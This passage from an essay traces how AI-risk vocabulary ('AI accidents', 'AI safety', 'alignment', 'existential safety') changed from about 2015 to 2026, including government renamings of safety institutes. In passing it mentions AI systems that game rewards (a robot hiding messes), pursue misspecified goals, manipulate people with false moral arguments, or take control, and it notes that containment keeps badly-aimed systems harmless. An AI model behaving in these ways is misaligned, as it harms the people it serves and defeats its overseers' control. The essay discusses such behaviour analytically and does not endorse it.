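- "AI risk" without an article is some amount of danger from AI, from whatever source.
- "AI risk" is also shorthand for the risk of a *catastrophic accident* in particular. Sharkey found this use at MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, among others, though he thought the other two were more common.

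He argued that the third sense made people seem to disagree more than they did. Someone who worries about crashing cars and biased software but not about superintelligence will say that "AI risk" is the wrong thing to worry about, even though they already accept that badly designed systems do unintended harm. If both sides spoke of accidents, they could place their worries on a single scale and disagree only about how far up to look. The scale would run from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, through a household robot that cooks the cat because its owner said to cook something, to a superintelligence that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense.

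Sharkey expected the word to help newcomers too, since "accident" rules out malice from the start. A junior official might lose some credibility by raising human extinction in a government office, but a discussion of accidents there would include the largest ones unless somebody chose to leave them out. He also pointed out that engineers talk about car accidents and bridge collapses, not "car risk" or "bridge risk".

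One reader, a public policy student, wrote that people gave them "a funny look" when they mentioned AI risks, and promised to try the new phrase. Others objected. One said that "AI accidents" didn't convey how large a disaster could be, and suggested "global catastrophic AI accidents" or "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system". Someone defending the essay accepted most of this, but thought the second suggestion would make people think of science fiction again.

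Another reader pointed out that robots often crash into things, so most of robotics could count as accident prevention. Students looking for a course on the alignment problem might end up in one on robot mishaps, and funders might be similarly confused. The reader added that chemists had relabelled their work "nanotechnology" when there was money in it. Sharkey thought such confusion unlikely but admitted that he was probably invested in his own idea.

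The most fundamental objection was to the word "accident." People normally use it for a departure from how a system usually behaves, but the central worry is a system that does exactly what its specification requires when the specification is wrong. Sharkey answered that "poor design" covers more than bugs in the code. That is true of his definition, but most listeners never see a definition, and the objection was about how they would understand the word.

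One commenter also asked whether "AI accidents" would take on the bad reputation of "AI risk", as euphemisms often do. The only reply was that this might happen but was no reason to give up on a better term. That is a fair answer if changing terms takes little effort. *We should start referring to the risk from unaligned AI as a type of accident risk* later made much the same proposal, so Sharkey's version had evidently not become standard.

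### Three cases and four names

The names differ most in which problems they leave out. A cleaning robot could break a vase because its designer rewarded it only for speed, a superintelligence could destroy much of what people value because its goal was badly specified, and a system that obeys its owner perfectly could help a dictator stay in power.

| Name | Broken vase | Superintelligence | Dictator's system |
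|---|---|---|---|
| "AI risk", plain meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "AI risk", Sharkey's third sense | No | Yes | No |
| "AI accidents" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "AI safety" | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| "Alignment" | Yes, in Russell's broad use | Yes | Depends on the definition |

A system that serves a dictator is the hardest case to classify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had left it unclear whether "AI safety" covers this kind of misuse. Avin's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018), called accident risk "AI safety" and malicious use "AI security", and suggested near-term reading on both. For the long term, he listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* under accidents and only a sad face under malicious use. The dictator's system is not "aligned" under MIRI's 2014 definition, which requires beneficial goals, but it is fully aligned if the word means following a particular person's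 values.

Some dangers from AI involve neither a malfunction nor a malicious actor. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, and Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to sorting existential risks into those two categories. The plain sense of "AI risk" includes such cases, while "AI accidents" leaves them out, which is an argument for keeping the phrase that Sharkey wanted people to use less.

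### Was respectability the motive?

About a decade later, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-time member of the community concerned with existential risk, wrote that people had adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as "an effort to legitimize" concern about extinction by broadening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. He thought the effort had partly worked, though it diluted the phrase enough that some researchers later promoted "AI existential safety" instead.

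Krueger offered this account in hindsight, as his own view and without documents. Yampolskiy and MIRI were using the vocabulary of AI safety before 2015, so Krueger's date fits the spread of the name better than its origin. The motive he describes is plausible for some people. Karnofsky was openly worried about how talk of AI risk would sound, and Russell had deliberately invited in people with no interest in superintelligence. It fits Amodei less well, since he said at the time that he wanted problems he could test. Both motives probably played a part, and a researcher who wanted testable problems had no reason to reject a respectable name for them.

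It is still unknown whether the name itself won anyone over. Surveys have asked AI researchers what they think about catastrophic risks, but no published experiment is known to have given them different names for the same work and compared their reactions. The closest experiment studied the public. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how participants were randomly assigned to read one of five definitions of AI and answered the same nine questions before and after. The experiment tested how well people understood AI, not whether a word put them off.

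In 2017, one of Sharkey's readers suggested testing the words "risk" and "accidents" on AI researchers in the next survey. Another warned that the result could mislead, because researchers might like "preventing AI accidents" while thinking only of self-driving cars. A useful experiment would therefore also have to ask researchers what they took the words to mean.

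## 2018–2026: how the new names spread, blurred and were replaced

While Sharkey was making his case for "AI accidents", technical researchers were settling on "alignment". Paul Christiano had been writing a blog called "AI Control", named after Bostrom's "control problem". In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" in an email thread and suggested "AI alignment". Christiano adopted the term and renamed his blog. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley, launched the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research, in April 2018. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, followed in July. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and that October Brian Christian published a popular book, *The Alignment Problem*.

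AI labs also adopted the word "alignment". OpenAI made Jan Leike its alignment team lead, and DeepMind published papers on alignment. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists among that year's new "AI safety organizations". So "alignment" had spread without replacing "safety" as the umbrella term. There is no known published count of how often each name appeared in papers or news over these years, so the chronology relies on dated documents and people's recollections.

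### Aligned, safe, or both

In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He meant this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an AI buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges, the AI has made a mistake but is still aligned. Yudkowsky had earlier used "alignment" much more broadly, for the whole subject of how to build very capable AI so that running it leads to good outcomes.

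Under Christiano's definition, an AI can be aligned and still cause a catastrophe. It might try to help its owner and, by mistake, build a more powerful successor with different motives. An AI can also be safe without being aligned. If engineers give a system terrible goals, it will harm nobody as long as they contain it well enough that it can't act on them.

Wei Dai, a long-time participant in these discussions, objected that the narrow definition excluded important problems from "alignment" and implied that they mattered less. An AI that was trying to help might, for instance, give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up, or persuade them with moral arguments that were convincing but wrong. He also worried that a reader who knew only the broad meaning might hear that Christiano was hopeful about "alignment" and conclude that Christiano was hopeful about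 the excluded problems too.

Christiano replied that the broad definition covered nearly all work on AI. Most of AI ethics would count as alignment research, and so would making systems more capable, if that happened to improve the outcome. He argued that people who defined the word that way could hardly complain when others stretched it. He conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems were urgent. Dai was right that Yudkowsky's broad usage came first, as Christiano eventually accepted, but Christiano had the better argument about which meaning is useful. Many researchers now say "intent alignment" when they mean Christiano's version.

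### After GPT-3

Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* credits GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI unveiled in 2020, with spreading the term "alignment" to the wider profession. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user could type the start of a list of fruits with their French names and let the model continue. The model could already translate, and alignment techniques trained it to do so when asked. Researchers who had thought it silly to talk about what an AI system was trying to do now had a commercial reason to care about it.

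According to Krueger, they began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. This usage drops the word "trying" from Christiano's definition, and with it the distinction between motive and ability. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* complained that when OpenAI taught GPT to understand and follow instructions better, it was improving the model's capability and calling the result alignment. Under Christiano's definition the complaint is half right, because understanding an instruction is an ability, while being disposed to follow it is a matter of motive.

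*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a forum post, divides the subject differently, into "aimability" (pointing an AI at any chosen goal) and "goalcraft" (choosing a good goal). The post's author ran some Twitter polls on what "alignment" meant, and respondents split fairly evenly between two definitions. Polls of one person's followers are poor evidence about the profession, but these suggest that even interested readers didn't agree on a meaning.

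Krueger thinks the confusion makes the situation look better than it is. When a company calls its model aligned, it means the model seems aligned to the people who tested it. They may have no reliable way to tell whether it is. Krueger calls this the assurance problem and thinks it may be harder to solve than alignment itself. Even if a model is aligned, it matters whose intentions it serves. A company could align its AI with its pursuit of profit, and the rest of humanity might lose out.

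### "Existential safety" and "notkilleveryoneism"

By 2020 some researchers wanted a name that would be harder to dilute. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons, including that most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those (they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*). They also noted that the idea had first become popular as science fiction, which put some academics off.

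Their own term was "existential safety", meaning the avoidance of human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's idea of existential risk, since it leaves out futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates. They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

They described existential safety as overlapping with ordinary AI safety without being part of it. A technique that stops self-driving cars from killing pedestrians might also work on far more powerful systems. If it doesn't, it could give engineers a false sense of security. Problems such as fairness and accountability, which people usually class as ethics, could become matters of survival once AI systems help run much of the world.

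Critch and Krueger avoided "alignment" as well. They thought its meaning was reasonably clear for one system and one person, but with many systems and many people it could mean either that each system is aligned with its own user or that the whole collection is aligned with everybody. They wrote about "delegation" instead, as when a chief executive hands work to an employee.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is blunter. In March 2023 MIRI published a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the established word in brackets. People are unlikely to think the term covers whether a chatbot is polite. But it also commits the speaker to a particular outcome, and one critic advised people not to use such language unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill everyone rather than, say, take control. One researcher expected every name for catastrophic risk to become watered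 down as it went mainstream, and another could imagine people saying "catastrophic risk" about an accident that killed dozens.

In an online exchange, Krueger argued that "alignment" was itself a rebranding, which the community had needed once "AI safety" became diluted. Another participant thought "alignment" had meant existential safety from the start, so it was not a rebranding, though it was perhaps a poor choice of word. Christiano said the name was meant to suggest pointing a system in a direction, and that Bensinger had offered it to him as a replacement for "control", which was also a technical problem.

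The record supports Christiano on the word's origin, since MIRI's 2014 drafts replaced "Friendly" with "aligned". Krueger's account fits some of what happened later. He recalls that before the word went mainstream, people often used it for the whole community worried about extinction, and for any technical work meant to prevent it.

Some people would rather have kept "safety". Steve Byrnes, in *Branding*, gave three reasons for preferring "AGI safety" to "AI alignment":

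- Engineers, politicians and military leaders already know and like the word "safety", whereas "alignment" means nothing to them at first.
- The field includes work that is not alignment, such as sealing systems off, limiting their impact and forecasting.
- Even "value alignment" is a slightly misleading name for its own problem. Love is a human value, but the aim is for AI to help people fall in love, not to fall in love itself.

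Someone replied that a friend who had visited Washington said military leaders disliked the word "safety". Byrnes had been thinking of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had programmes called Safe Genes and Safe Autonomy. Other people in the field disliked "safety" because it seemed to make avoiding harm the whole goal. They wanted AI to make the future go very well, which a harmless but useless AI would not do.

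### "Extinction" and "safety" in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. "Extinction" was the most explicit term of all. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had all signed the 2015 open letter, which did not contain the word "risk". Dario Amodei, who had kept extreme scenarios out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and was by then the head of Anthropic, also signed the 2023 statement.

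The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. They wrote in their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". Signing this statement revealed much more about a person's fears than signing the 2015 letter, but not whether they expected an accident, deliberate misuse or something else. The statement also shows that many leading researchers would accept an alarming word by 2023. We can't tell from it whether seven years of calmer vocabulary had prepared them to do so, because AI had also become far more capable in that time.

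Governments chose the name "AI safety". In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States set up an AI Safety Institute. The name suited officials for the reason Byrnes had given, and it did not commit them to a view on extinction.

### Two complaints about "safety"

Some critics thought "AI safety" covered too little. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of Amodei's research problems with real failures. One was a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. This was nominally a case of unsafe exploration, in which a system does harm while still learning. But Uber's managers rarely reviewed how the drivers supervising its cars behaved, though they could have, and American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

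Raji and Dobbe also questioned the idea that harm is a departure from what the designer intended. Netflix, for example, released users' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and some users sued over their privacy. If a company knowingly sacrifices other people's interests, its system is working as the company intended. Raji and Dobbe wanted a "socio-technical" account that would cover power, working practices and the people affected, including the poorly paid workers who label the data.

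Their examples show that a vocabulary of technical accidents misses much of what goes wrong, but not that the technical problems are unreal. The paper acknowledges that the existing terms capture a range of failures. Critch and Krueger had already offered a partial reconciliation in 2020 by arguing that present ethical problems could later become existential ones.

Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, thought the term "AI safety" wrongly implied that the danger lay in the technology rather than in how people used it. In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". Ng approved, and his letter that week, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, argued that nobody talks about "laptop safety" because a laptop, like AI, is neither safe nor unsafe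 until somebody uses it. He preferred "responsible AI" because it would remind people that it is up to them not to build harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes. He also believed that the Bletchley summit had slowed down AI in Europe by wasting time on science fiction, without making anyone safer.

Ng granted that some machines, such as aeroplanes, are different. An aeroplane is unsafe if it is likely to crash even with a skilled pilot, and the fault then lies in how its makers built it. This concession weakens his argument, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about faults of that kind. A robot that hides messes to earn its reward will do so however responsibly its owner behaves. Ng grouped AI with laptops because it has many uses, but a technology with many uses can still be badly made. His preferred term does suit the failures at Uber and Netflix, where people made the crucial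 choices.

### "Security", "standards" and "super intelligence"

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a team to study criminal misuse, but Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that its work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

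Ten days later, Kyle (2025) added in a letter to the head of Parliament's science committee that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body. "Security" usually suggests protection against enemies rather than accidents, but Kyle included accidents too. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, for the possibility that danger would come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which in effect also answered Ng.

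The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, read the change as a turn towards defence, and warned that weaknesses in the companies' models could endanger national security. Krueger, who had been a founding research director at the British institute, suggested a political cause for the general shift. He wrote in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss it, and that this had led to some rebranding as "AI security". In 2020 he and Critch had listed politicisation among the things that could ruin discussion of existential safety. The British government pointedly excluded bias and free speech, which fits his explanation, but no official document gives that reason.

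The American government was more open about its politics. On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center would still make sure that AI systems met national security standards. Carvao (2025), commenting the next day, found the statement's language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

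Both governments had dropped "safety" from the names, but they gave the renamed bodies different priorities. Kyle wanted his institute to consider risks whose full extent nobody yet knew. The US Department of Commerce told its center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves less room for unprecedented disasters.

The American name did not last either. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) called it a "security" center, although that word was not in its name. The center was still CAISI on 21 July, when *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that its director had resigned. By 12 October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had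 become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No official explanation for the change is known. In 2016 the White House had concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy, but ten years later the word was in a government agency's name, without any suggestion of danger.

### Usage in 2026

Not everyone outside government dropped the word "safety". In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still described the American body by its original subject. Bengio's international review has kept "AI Safety" in its name and, as Krueger notes, covers much more than extinction. In June 2026, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page gave the institute's mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is almost exactly what Open Philanthropy had called its cause in 2015.

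AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, a glossary for newcomers, calls the distinctions between the names vague. It defines "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI and adds that people often use the term for existential risk in particular, as the site itself does. It reserves "AI existential safety" for preventing dangers on the scale of human extinction, and "alignment" for getting AI to pursue the right goals.

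Among researchers, "AI safety" and "AI alignment" may have swapped reputations. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual term for technical work on existential risk, and that it was more specific. More recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The remark comes from a single unnamed researcher, but it would make sense if "alignment" had become an ordinary part of building language models while "safety" had become a political word.
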